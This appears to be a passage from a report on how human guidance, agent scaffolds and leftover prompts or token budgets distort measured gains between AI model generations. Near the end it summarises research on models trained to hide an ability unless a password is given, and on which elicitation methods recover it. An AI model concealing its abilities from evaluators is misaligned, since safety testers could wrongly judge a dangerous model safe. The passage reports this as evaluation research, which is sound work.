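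A third benchmark, about bugs that quietly make a training run worse, gives better evidence that guidance during the work helps. The agent already had detailed instructions, but after five rounds Muse Spark still scored above 92 on the agent's tasks. Li and colleagues then split the run into two branches. In one, the agent continued alone and the score fell to 88.1. In the other, a person gave three instructions about how to build the tasks, such as making the solver work on a job that lasts several hours, and the score fell to 64.2. Each branch was run only once, but both started from the same point.

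The people deserve much of the credit for these harder benchmarks because they decided what made a task hard. The agent still had to turn their direction into working environments, graders and solutions, which an agent from a few years earlier could not have done with any amount of advice. The experiment used only one agent model, so it can't show whether a newer one would make better use of the same instructions or need fewer of them.

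### Choosing among outputs

A person can improve the result without telling the model anything, by choosing among its outputs. Choosing one of eight outputs adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information.

Those 3 bits can raise the success rate a lot. If each output has an independent chance p of being right, and the person always recognises a right one, the success rate is Pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight outputs is right. With p at 10%, that is 57%. An upgrade that raises p to 20% adds 10 points to a single autonomous run, but 26 points for someone who picks the best of eight (57% to 83%). With stronger models, the single run can gain more. Raising p from 40% to 70% adds 30 points to a single run and less than 2 points to the best of eight, because picking from eight of the older model's outputs already succeeded 98% of the time.

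These figures assume that the person can tell right from wrong. Suppose she accepts 90% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones, and stops at the first one she accepts. With p at 10%, she ends up with a right answer 40% of the time, a wrong one 40% of the time, and none the remaining 20%. Kambhampati doubted the value of human prompting when the person can't verify the answer, and the same doubt applies to choosing among outputs.

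The figures are also calculated as if every task were equally hard, which isn't true of DeskCraft's tasks or METR's. In repeated runs on some of the standard tasks, Kimi-K2.6 solved 28.7% on one attempt and 45.6% on at least one of six. If every task had the same chance of success, it would have solved 87% at least once in six attempts. A person choosing among the attempts can't help on tasks where all six failed.

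Whether the success counts as the model's depends largely on whether a program could have made the choice. If a test suite could pick the right output, a scaffold could generate eight and keep the one that passes, without a person. If only an expert could, the model can produce the right answer but needs the expert to identify it. One could credit the model because it wrote every word of the chosen output, or credit the person because the model also wrote the seven wrong ones without indicating which output was right.

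Counting the bits a person supplies doesn't settle how much they contributed. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) examines a score that credits people according to how much their input helps a language model predict the finished text. A title plus a few copied ID numbers earned more credit than a request containing the article's key ideas. The same articles scored an average of 85% or 15% human, depending on whether the evaluator saw the full prompt or only what the user had typed.

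People are also unreliable judges of how much they contributed. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, traced who had shaped the goals in 638 real collaborations. The models accounted for 11–26% of this shaping overall, but for substantially more of the small, concrete requirements. In a separate user study, participants who saw this kind of analysis of their work changed their estimates of who had contributed what by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale.

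People also choose which problems to try and which successes to announce. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with getting the first solution to one of its open mathematics problems, in a chat with GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch then ran other models on the problem in its own scaffold, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved it at least some of the time. That is good evidence that models could find the solution without Barreto and Price, but it doesn't show how often a model would solve a problem that nobody had singled out as solvable.

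In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom removed that kind of choice by fixing a list of 68 open problems in advance and running five AI systems on all of them autonomously, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems. Any solution to an open problem is impressive, but someone who had seen only the announced successes would probably have guessed a higher rate.

### Taking over a step

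The case for crediting the model is weakest when a person does part of the work. Human takeover in *ProSoftArena* raised Qwen2.5-VL's success rate from 6.7% to 66.7%, which earlier looked like a sign that the model could do much of the work. The tasks required a series of operations in Visual Studio Code, a code editor, and an expert could take over the mouse and keyboard at any moment.

The time spent suggests that the expert may have done most of the job. The expert stepped in 3.9 times per task and operated the software for 62 seconds in total, not counting time spent watching. People working alone average 83 seconds on tasks at this level across all the programs in the benchmark, though the comparison is rough because it includes other software. Qwen's 66.7% is therefore weak evidence of what Qwen can do.

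Takeover also cut GPT-5's lead over Qwen from 20 points to less than 7, but the expert had to operate for only 48 seconds per task with GPT-5. The expert time saved is a better measure of GPT-5's advantage than the success rate, which includes the expert's own work.

An agent could deserve credit for recognizing a step it can't do and handing it over. *ProSoftArena* tested this by letting agents request help, after which the expert performed the requested action. Qwen's success rate rose only to 13.3% and GPT-5's from 26.7% to 33.3%, increases that probably amount to one task each. The agents rarely asked for help, averaging 0.2 and 0.3 requests per task. On the simpler tasks neither model asked, although GPT-5 failed 44% of them and Qwen 61%.

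## How scaffold design raises or hides a model's gains

In an autonomous run nobody adds requirements or hints, so the model learns about its task only through the scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines a scaffold as three procedures that repeat until the run ends. One builds the text the model sees, another carries out the action the model requests and records the result, and a third checks whether to stop. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, divides a scaffold into seven subsystems, though it also includes a basic scaffold of only 90 lines. Any of these parts can hold back a better model or make up for the weaknesses of a worse one.

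### Context and memory

A long run can produce more text than fits in the model's context window, so the scaffold has to shorten the history or let the run fail. To measure what shortening the history and other mechanisms contribute, Wang and colleagues built a simple scaffold called MH-Lab and switched off one mechanism at a time. One set of tasks has 24 hospital office jobs done in a web browser, such as resolving an insurance denial. A run passes only if the final state passes every check, and each request to the model can hold 65,536 tokens (roughly 50,000 words).

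Two open-weight models tried each task three times. The scores for the reduced versions come from subtracting the measured losses from the full scaffold's scores, so they are approximate:

| Version of the scaffold | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 18% | 44% | 26 points |
| No summaries of old history | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| No written plan | 0% | 44% | 44 points |
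| Tools hidden behind a search function | 3% | 44% | 41 points |

Without summaries, the history exceeded the limit in 67 of Qwen's 72 runs and 48 of GPT-OSS's 65. Both models failed almost every task, and the better one lost nearly all of its lead.

Removing the plan had the opposite effect. The plan is a list of finished and unfinished steps that the model keeps and the scaffold shows it on every turn. Without it, GPT-OSS's median run shrank from 176.5 turns to 63 and its success disappeared, while Qwen's pass rate didn't change. The plan had been compensating for GPT-OSS's tendency to stop early. A team that replaced GPT-OSS with Qwen could therefore measure a gain of 4 points or 44, depending on which mechanism its scaffold lacked. With only 24 tasks, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between 4 and 44 is too large to be explained by the small sample.

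*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on programming tasks, using three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model. Planning raised the weaker models' pass rates by keeping them going long enough to attempt an edit. The stronger models solved about as many tasks with or without planning, but planning cut redundant checks after an edit and made their runs cheaper. A plan can therefore shrink the gap in pass rates between weak and strong models.

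Shortening an agent's history helps mainly when the history would otherwise fill the context window. Fan and colleagues varied the window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and found that managing the context helped most when the window was small, mainly by preventing overflow. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a scaffold that shortens older tool results as the window fills. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, reports that this roughly doubled the share of target tests the agent fixed when the window was tight and did almost nothing when it was wide. When Wang and colleagues ran five existing scaffolds at the models' normal window sizes, summarization triggered in only 2–5% of runs, so it could explain little of the difference between those scaffolds.

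Memory outside the context window doesn't always help. Fan and colleagues gave models a tool for retrieving text that had been removed from the window, but the models rarely used it and solved no more tasks. Stored memory can also distract a model from a better source. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, compared a personal assistant made by their company, Wajo, with models that had the same tools but only basic instructions. For requests that depended on the user's contacts, the models with basic instructions searched the address book first. The assistant often checked its own memory instead and, when it found nothing there, asked the user or worked around the missing detail.

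### Tools and edit formats

A model can act only through the operations its scaffold supports. Fan and colleagues compared ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files with a command line alone. The ready-made tools helped models that were weak at writing commands. Models that were good at it did as well with only the command line, and more cheaply, because they could combine several operations in one call. If a new model's main improvement is in writing commands, a scaffold with ready-made tools may hide it.

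The edit tool in the same scaffold replaces one exact string in a file with another. If the model gets a single space wrong in the old string, it receives an error, even if it has worked out the correct fix. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists a case in which a developer, Can Bölük, changed the edit tool and the score rose about tenfold. If the score was a pass rate, it must have started at about 10% or below, so the model was probably finding the right edits but failing to write them in the required format.

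Extra tools can also make an agent perform worse. Zhang and colleagues cite an account from the software company Vercel, whose agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after the company cut its tools from 15 to 2.

Some scaffolds save space by hiding tools until the model searches for them. In MH-Lab's version, the model must run the tool it finds through a separate function. Both models tended to find the right tool but call it directly by name, which the scaffold rejected. On a set of clinical calculations, Qwen did this in 95 of 96 runs and used three times as many tokens to reach the same score. In Hermes, an existing scaffold, turning off tool search raised Qwen's success on 12 browser tasks from 17% to 50%. Wang and colleagues recommend letting the model call a tool directly once it has found it, as Claude Code does.

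### Retries, stopping rules and time limits

Zhang and colleagues tested the value of retries and checks with three models that ranked close together on a coding leaderboard. Each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks for fixes to real software, twice in each of three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold has no retries and never compresses the history. A second one adds both, and the full version also makes the model check its work at each step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. The pass rates were:

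| | Minimal | With retries and compression | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Moving from the minimal scaffold to the full one added 8.5 to 13 points. The last set of features added 9 points for GLM-5.1 but only 1.5 for Kimi K2.6, perhaps because forced checking helps most when a model is often confident in wrong answers.

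A different model came first in each scaffold. Zhang and colleagues compare how two scaffolds order a pair of models and count six reversals in nine comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Two models have only two possible orders, so at least two of the three scaffolds must agree on each pair. That allows at most two reversals per pair, or six in all, and coin tosses would produce 4.5 on average. Kimi's lead in the middle column is one run out of 200.

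Scaffolds also differ in whether the model picks each action or the program moves it through fixed stages, a distinction made in *Pairing Matters* (2026). Fixed stages can stop a weak model from straying from the task, but they can also prevent a strong one from going back to fix something. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) saw signs of this in the transcripts they examined for *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. Terminus-2 pushed models through planning, execution and completion, while Claude Code and Codex let them keep revising. GPT-5.4 gave up on difficult tasks more often in Terminus-2 than in Codex.

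A run can also end without any answer. *MedicalHarness* compared five scaffolds on clinical calculations and questions about long patient histories, and the share of runs that produced an answer differed between scaffolds by up to 54 percentage points. On the questions that every scaffold answered, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of the ten comparisons. With Qwen, the ZeroClaw scaffold hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs. A better model can't raise the score of these runs unless it also finishes within the limit.

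How an evaluation treats unfinished runs can change which scaffold scores higher. Arjmandi ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own scaffold and in deepagents, a neutral scaffold that works with models from several companies. He also ran GPT-5.5 in both OpenAI's scaffold and deepagents, and two other models only in deepagents. The program stopped any run that reached 20 minutes and graded whatever code existed. It stopped 81 of the graded runs, and 22 of those already had a correct fix.

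With Opus, the time limit stopped 32 of 160 runs in deepagents but only one in Anthropic's scaffold. As graded, deepagents had 80 passes and Anthropic's scaffold had 78. If every timeout had counted as a failure, as an early design document specified, deepagents would have had 69 passes and Anthropic's scaffold would still have had 78.

Harbor-Index is a set of 82 difficult tasks. Shi and colleagues typically set each task's time limit at 1.2 times the duration of the fastest leading model's run. The six lower-scoring models ran out of time in 36.7% of runs, compared with 18.7% for the top three. Some of that difference may come from speed, not ability. A slower model that would have solved a task with ten more minutes gets the same score as one that made no progress.

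### Separating the model from the scaffold

Wang and colleagues split each score into five parts:

score = mean + model + scaffold + model-by-scaffold term + noise

The mean is the average score across all the models and scaffolds tested. The model part is how far a model's average over all scaffolds is above or below that mean, and the scaffold part is how far a scaffold's average over all models is above or below it. The model-by-scaffold term is what remains of a pairing's average score after subtracting the mean, the model part and the scaffold part. It is positive if the two work together better than expected from their separate averages. Noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same pairing.

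The gain from an upgrade is the new model's score minus the old one's in the same scaffold. The mean and the scaffold part are the same for both models, so they cancel:

gain = (new model − old model) + (new model's term in this scaffold − old model's term in this scaffold) + noise

The part of the gain that comes from the models alone is the same in every scaffold. So if the gain is larger in one scaffold than in another by more than noise can explain, the model-by-scaffold terms must differ. The interaction effect between interactive use and autonomous runs has the same form, with settings in place of scaffolds.

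A scaffold can change models' scores a lot without changing the gain from one model to another. Zhang and colleagues report that on 50 programming tasks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold called SWE-Agent and 34% in one called HAL Generalist. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% and 12%. Both scored 34 points lower in HAL Generalist, so Sonnet led by 22 points in either scaffold.

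The opposite happened with the hospital browser tasks when the same two models ran in existing scaffolds:

| | Codex | Claude Code | Average of five scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 26% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42% | 47% | 40.0% |
| Qwen's lead | 42 points | 21 points | 34.2 points |

The model terms alone give Qwen a 34.2-point lead. The model-by-scaffold terms add 7.8 points to that lead in Codex and subtract 13.2 in Claude Code, so the lead is 21 points larger in Codex. GPT-OSS accounts for most of this difference because it solved nothing in Codex.

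Wang and colleagues tested five open-weight models with five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, running each combination three times. They calculated each component's share of the total variation by squaring the component, summing it over all runs and dividing by the total. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between model and scaffold for 12%, and noise for 18%.

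The 12% share understates the size of the model-by-scaffold term because the shares are of squared differences. The square root of 12/58 is about 0.45, so a typical model-by-scaffold term was a little under half as large as a typical model term. The shares also varied with the task, and for questions about long patient histories, the scaffold and the model-by-scaffold term together reached 40%.

### Why studies disagree about the size of the effect

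Zhang and colleagues argue that, among comparable leading models on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the model. The Harbor study by Shi and colleagues concludes that the model matters more. It covers 8 models on 54 benchmarks, with each model running in Terminus-2 and in its own company's scaffold. Most of the conflict disappears when the differences are in percentage points:

| Comparison | Difference between models | Difference between scaffolds |
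|---|---|---|
| Three similar models in Zhang's three scaffolds | 2.5 to 5 | 8.5 to 13 |
| Six leading models on SWE-bench Pro, from Zhang's survey of leaderboards | 4.9 | 9.5 (Claude Opus 4.5 only) |
| Eight models of very different strength in the Harbor study | 45 | 9 |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in Arjmandi's study | 4 to 7 | about 1 |

In the first three rows, changing the scaffold moves scores by roughly 10 points. The difference between models ranges from 2.5 to 45 points because the researchers chose different models. Zhang and colleagues picked three that were nearly tied, so they found that scaffolds account for 7.8 times as much variance as models. The Harbor study included models from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so it found that the spread between models is 5.2 times the spread between scaffolds. A team replacing a small model with a flagship will probably see the gain in any reasonable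 scaffold, but a team choosing between two flagships might not.

The size of the difference also depends on which scaffolds are compared. The 34-point drops on HAL come from replacing SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for fixing software, with a general-purpose one. Arjmandi compared mature products that all suit programming, so a smaller difference is unsurprising.

His average also combines larger effects that differ by type of task. Compared with deepagents, Opus scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's scaffold, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's. But Opus scored 9.0 points lower on 61 tasks from private code repositories and 23.7 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems, differences that nearly cancel when weighted by the number of tasks. On the repository tasks, GPT-5.5 led Opus by 4.1 points when each ran in its own company's scaffold and trailed by 6.5 when both ran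 in deepagents.

Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and calls it a pattern for a new study to test. When he randomly shuffled the repository and contest labels, a difference this large appeared only about 3 times in 1,000, but he could have divided the tasks in other ways. His pool of 80 tasks also over-represents those on which the two companies' products had disagreed in an earlier round. The averages are imprecise, with a 95% interval for Opus that runs from 10 points worse in Anthropic's scaffold to 7.5 points better.

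Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found more evidence that averages conceal scaffold effects. They analysed nine benchmarks from HAL, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. With a new scaffold, a model can solve different tasks and still get the same total score.

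Hardy and colleagues also measured whether two scaffolds rank models in the same order. Their coefficient is the share of the variation between models' scores that two scaffolds have in common, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). It ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which has agents reproduce scientific results. On Online-Mind2Web, the top model in one scaffold could easily lose its place in another. The estimates are rough because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58.

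Adding tasks wouldn't solve this problem, because every extra task would test the same pairings of model and scaffold. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability of Online-Mind2Web's model ranking would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Testing the models in more scaffolds would help, because it averages out the model-by-scaffold terms. This matters to a team choosing a model to use across scaffolds, but a team that will use only one can count the model-by-scaffold term as part of the result it wants.

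### The same feedback in two scaffolds

A scaffold can also affect how much a model improves after feedback. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, rebuilt 129 tasks from real users' sessions with coding agents. Each model produced a first version in Claude Code or OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. An AI judge scored the result on accuracy, code quality and user experience, and other agents turned its criticisms into instructions for a revision. The model then revised its work in the same scaffold, and the judge scored it again. Two models' scores, out of 100, were:

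| Model and scaffold | First version | After feedback | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 in Claude Code | 84.8 | 97.3 | 12.5 |
| GLM-5.3 in OpenHands | 84.9 | 90.4 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 76.9 | 96.1 | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenHands | 85.7 | 93.8 | 8.0 |

GLM-5.3 started at the same level in both scaffolds but finished 6.9 points higher in Claude Code. The largest difference was in user experience, which rose by 23 points in Claude Code and 6 in OpenHands. GLM-5.3 improved more of its individual results in OpenHands (94 of 129, compared with 83 in Claude Code), so its smaller average gain there must come from smaller improvements or larger declines. Someone who tested the model only in OpenHands might conclude that it was poor at using feedback.

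DeepSeek's case is less clear because it started 8.9 points lower in Claude Code and had more to fix. GPT-5.5 improved by 11.8 points in both scaffolds, so not every model gained more in Claude Code. In a separate comparison with five of the models, repeating the original request improved results less than the specific criticisms did. The experiment doesn't show which part of Claude Code helped GLM-5.3.

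A model's lead in these scores also varies with the scaffold and with feedback. Claude Fable 5's first versions beat DeepSeek's by 15.6 points in Claude Code and by 3.3 in OpenHands. After feedback, its lead was 1.2 points in Claude Code and 2.2 in OpenHands.

### Whether scaffolds matter less as models improve

Zhang and colleagues argue that even a very capable model will need more than a command line and its own ability to manage its history and check its work. A model receives only the input the scaffold gives it, they argue, and retains nothing between steps except what the scaffold returns. A better model makes fewer errors, but in their view the response to an error still depends on the scaffold. They point out that Claude Code's developers redesigned its components as models improved instead of removing them.

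They claim more than their argument supports. A bare loop that returns each command's output already shows the model when a test fails. How it responds to the failure depends largely on the model, and Kwa and colleagues found that a later model adapted to its mistakes much better than GPT-4 did.

Experiments by Fan and colleagues suggest that some parts of a scaffold lose value with stronger models. Planning and ready-made tools raised the success of weaker models but made little difference to stronger ones. Olieslagers and colleagues report a similar pattern for Wajo's scaffold, which they ran on one fixed model. Without its safety checks, the scaffold's errand completion rate beat that of GLM 5.3 Flash with basic instructions by 21 points, GPT-5.6 Sol by 18 and Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three, by 5. But this is a company testing its own product, and two of the three comparisons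 change the model as well as the scaffold.

Harbor-Index points the other way. Its three highest-scoring models gained the most from their own companies' scaffolds, which raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by 8.5 points over Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.8's by 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 2.4. The other six models ran in Claude Code, and their scores changed by between −2.4 and +1.2 points. Comparing GPT-5.5 with GLM 5.2, one of those six, gives:

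| | Codex (GPT-5.5) or Claude Code (GLM 5.2) | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.5's lead | 19.5 points | 9.7 points |

GPT-5.5's lead is half as large in the simpler scaffold, Terminus-2. Each combination of model and scaffold ran once on 82 tasks. Compared with their results in Terminus-2, GPT-5.5 completed seven more tasks in Codex and GLM completed one fewer in Claude Code. The top three models also had the advantage of scaffolds from their own developers, who can adapt the model and the scaffold to each other. Shi and colleagues attribute part of the difference between scaffolds to Terminus-2's lack of built-in tools for images and the web.

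Most of these results fit a distinction between scaffold parts that substitute for a skill and parts that provide a resource. A plan or a ready-made search tool stops being useful once the model has the skill it substitutes for. Skill can't replace web access, room for the history or enough time, and a stronger model may even benefit more from them, as Qwen did from the summaries in MH-Lab.

With strong models, a scaffold's effect may also show up in cost rather than in the pass rate. Arjmandi's two scaffolds solved almost the same number of tasks with Opus 4.8, but at list prices deepagents cost about 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as the other scaffold. With GPT-5.5 it cost about 1.2 times as much. The Opus figure is uncertain because 58 runs on the Anthropic account left no usage record, and the missing spending is large enough to change which scaffold cost more.

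## Elicitation gaps: prompts, budgets and settings left over from an older model

Even in a good scaffold, a newer model can score below its best because its prompts, limits and settings were chosen for its predecessor. This shortfall is called the elicitation gap because evaluators use "elicitation" to mean drawing out what a model can do.

A precise definition needs a stated set of methods and a stated budget. Suppose an evaluator will consider a set of methods M, such as five prompts at three levels of reasoning effort, and can spend at most B. If S(m) is the model's expected score with method m, then

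gap = (highest S(m) for any method in M that costs no more than B) − (observed score)

Trying more methods or a larger budget can raise the best score found but never lower it. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so an evaluator can show that a gap is at least 8 points, for example, but can't rule out a larger one. A tuned score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. The evaluator still has to retest the best method on fresh tasks, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck.

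### What there is to tune, and what it costs

Prompt wording is the easiest thing to change. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks. Getting the models to reason step by step raised their average score from 61.4% to 66.2%. With automatic tools that also searched for better instructions and examples, the average was 66.3%.

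Solved examples in the prompt can help more. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested six prompt optimization tools on eight models. The best tool raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's share of solved chess puzzles from 26.3% to 33.9%, using prompts made up mostly of examples. The whole study cost about $800, but longer prompts make every later call more expensive.

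Higher reasoning effort also raises the cost of each call. The trade-off depends on the field and can be especially pronounced in advanced mathematics, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union.

Token budgets matter a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the limits for six models at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Raising the limit from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, though the sample had only 12 problems. On SWE-bench Pro, where the usual limit is already as high as 16 million, raising it to 30 million added 0.3 points. AISI's *Evidence for inference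 scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 per run with a 50-million-token limit. At that price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model.

Letting a model submit repeatedly also raises scores. In the AISI experiments, it added 6 to 17 points to the first-submission score, depending on the benchmark. But these scores count a task as solved if any submission was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, so someone who receives just one of the answers won't get the full benefit.

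Fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of the task, usually takes the most work. It needs a training set and either the model's weights or a vendor's fine-tuning service, while the other methods work with any model a team can query.

### A hundred hours for one model and none for the other

In interactive use, a person does some of this tuning without planning to, by rephrasing a request the model misread or by typing "continue" when an agent stops too early, which extends its budget. But a program keeps sending the prompts written for an earlier model. *Harness-Zero* (2026) argues that scaffold code has the same problem, because it contains assumptions about how a model should act that go out of date as models change.

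Here is an invented example. Without tuning, the older model passes 50% of a team's tasks and the newer one 66%, a true gain of 16 points. The team's engineers have spent 100 hours tuning the pipeline's prompts for the older model, which added 12 points. They have spent no time on the newer model, and the old prompts do nothing for it. In interactive use, people get the same 12 points out of either model by adjusting their prompts as they go:

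| Invented pass rates | Interactive use | Autonomous run |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 62% | 62% |
| Newer model | 78% | 66% |
| Gain | +16 points | +4 points |

The measured gain in autonomous runs is the true gain minus the older model's tuning advantage, or 16 − 12 = 4 points. The +12 interaction effect comes entirely from the unequal tuning. Unequal tuning could explain Valentine's flat results with his security scanner, as a commenter on his post suggested.

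The leftover prompts may help or harm the newer model, and tuning may be worth more to one model than to the other. Let r be the points that 100 hours of its own tuning would add to the newer model, and t the points that the older model's prompts add to it. If the true gain is the difference between the two models after equal tuning, then

measured gain = true gain − (r − t)

The term r − t is the newer model's elicitation gap for 100 hours of tuning. If the old prompts work as well on the newer model as prompts tuned for it would, the measured gain is correct. If they harm its performance, t is negative and the error is larger than r.

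Closing the gap takes time. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that Tursio, a company with a product built on language models, took a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model the first time. The company later reduced this to a couple of weeks by running a set of test tasks on the new model, rewriting the prompts for those that failed, and repeating until all of them passed.

A program can also adapt as it runs, but this takes more model calls. In *Harness-Zero*, a second copy of the same model monitors the first, consults written guidance and decides when to step in. This setup averaged 81.1% over six test settings, compared with 78.1% for scaffold code improved by automatic search and 68.6% for a basic scaffold.

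### How well old prompts carry over

Prompt rules that help one model can cause errors in a later one. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, gave three OpenAI models school-level maths problems with a prompt that forbade common sense and any information not in the question. One problem says that a party host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't turn up. When told only to think step by step, GPT-4o reduced the number of bags twice for the missing guests. With the strict rules, it got the answer right. The same rules made GPT-5 too literal, which caused errors.

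| Prompt | GPT-4o (100 problems) | GPT-5 (1,317 problems) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 93.0% | 96.4% | +3.4 points |
| Strict rules | 97.0% | 94.0% | −3.0 points |

A team that kept the strict rules would have concluded that the upgrade made results worse. The comparison is rough because the samples differ in size and both models scored close to the maximum, but the drop in GPT-5's score under the rules amounts to about 31 problems on the full set.

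In a larger test, Lesort and colleagues took the prompt tuned for each of seven models and tried it on seven other models, making 49 combinations. Scores rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. Flash Lite's prompt had produced the largest gain on its own model, but it lowered the scores of five of the seven others. Another model's prompt raised the scores of all seven models it was tried on, by up to 3.1 points.

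Sometimes an old prompt doesn't need fixing. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) tested a prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Neither manual nor automatic changes clearly improved it, so r was apparently no larger than t in that case. A team can't assume that an old prompt does or doesn't need changes, but comparing it with a short, plain one is an easy way to detect harmful instructions.

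### Tuning both models equally

Tuning prompts equally for both models can also shrink a newer model's lead. Aali and colleagues applied the same prompting methods to GPT-4o and to o3 Mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model. o3 Mini led by 9.9 points with the standard leaderboard prompt and by 7.3 with each model's best prompt. On a benchmark of medical calculations, its 13-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet disappeared once Claude was prompted to reason step by step. o3 Mini already reasoned that way, so it had less to gain from the prompt.

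Lesort and colleagues' results include two inexpensive OpenAI models from different generations, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 5.8% and 31.7% on the puzzles before tuning. None of the six tools raised Luna's average, and GPT-4o Mini reached at most 5.9%, so the gain between generations was about 26 points with or without tuning. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites two studies of scaffold tuning in which weaker or mid-range models benefited more than the strongest ones. If that pattern is general, r will often be small for a new flagship, and its elicitation gap will come mostly from old instructions that hinder it.

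Tuning instructions can change how models rank against each other. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, tuned the instructions for five anonymous models from 2024 on eight sets of tasks. The rankings before and after had an average rank correlation of 0.23, which means only about six of every ten pairs of models kept their order. Some of the change may be chance, since the researchers ran each optimization only once.

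These prompt studies mostly use short questions. The best evidence on long tasks is the AISI experiment, which ran three generations each of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) with the same scaffold, prompts and token budgets. Using the same settings tended to widen the newer models' lead. At large budgets they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early while most of the later ones kept gaining. The experiment did not equalise how well the setup was tuned to each model, so the shared prompt may still have suited one generation better than another.

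A token limit left over from an older model can hide much of a newer model's improvement. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year's leading models was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, and they made almost no difference on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

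A poor result after an upgrade isn't always an elicitation gap. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. More tuning might restore performance on some of those tasks, but the newer model may be worse at others.

### From hidden abilities to published budgets

Early interest in elicitation came from safety testing, where an underestimate could lead an evaluator to call a dangerous model safe. A 2023 estimate equated the benefit of methods applied after training, such as better prompts and tools, with that of 5 to 20 times more training compute. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* still uses that range, but the range describes the models of 2023. The results for o3 Mini and Luna suggest that prompting alone now helps much less with models that reason at length.

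*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper, tested elicitation methods on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Because the password reveals the full ability, an experimenter can measure exactly how much each method misses, which is impossible with an ordinary model. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the models that hid it best. Prompting can therefore fail completely while the ability is still there. We can learn little from this about how much performance a leftover prompt loses, because these models were trained to hide their abilities.

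Evaluators then turned to standard procedures. In its protocol, AISI asks its researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot, fix gross failures and report methods that didn't work. It also warns that elicitation methods transfer poorly between models and tasks, which is a good reason to test an old set-up before reusing it.

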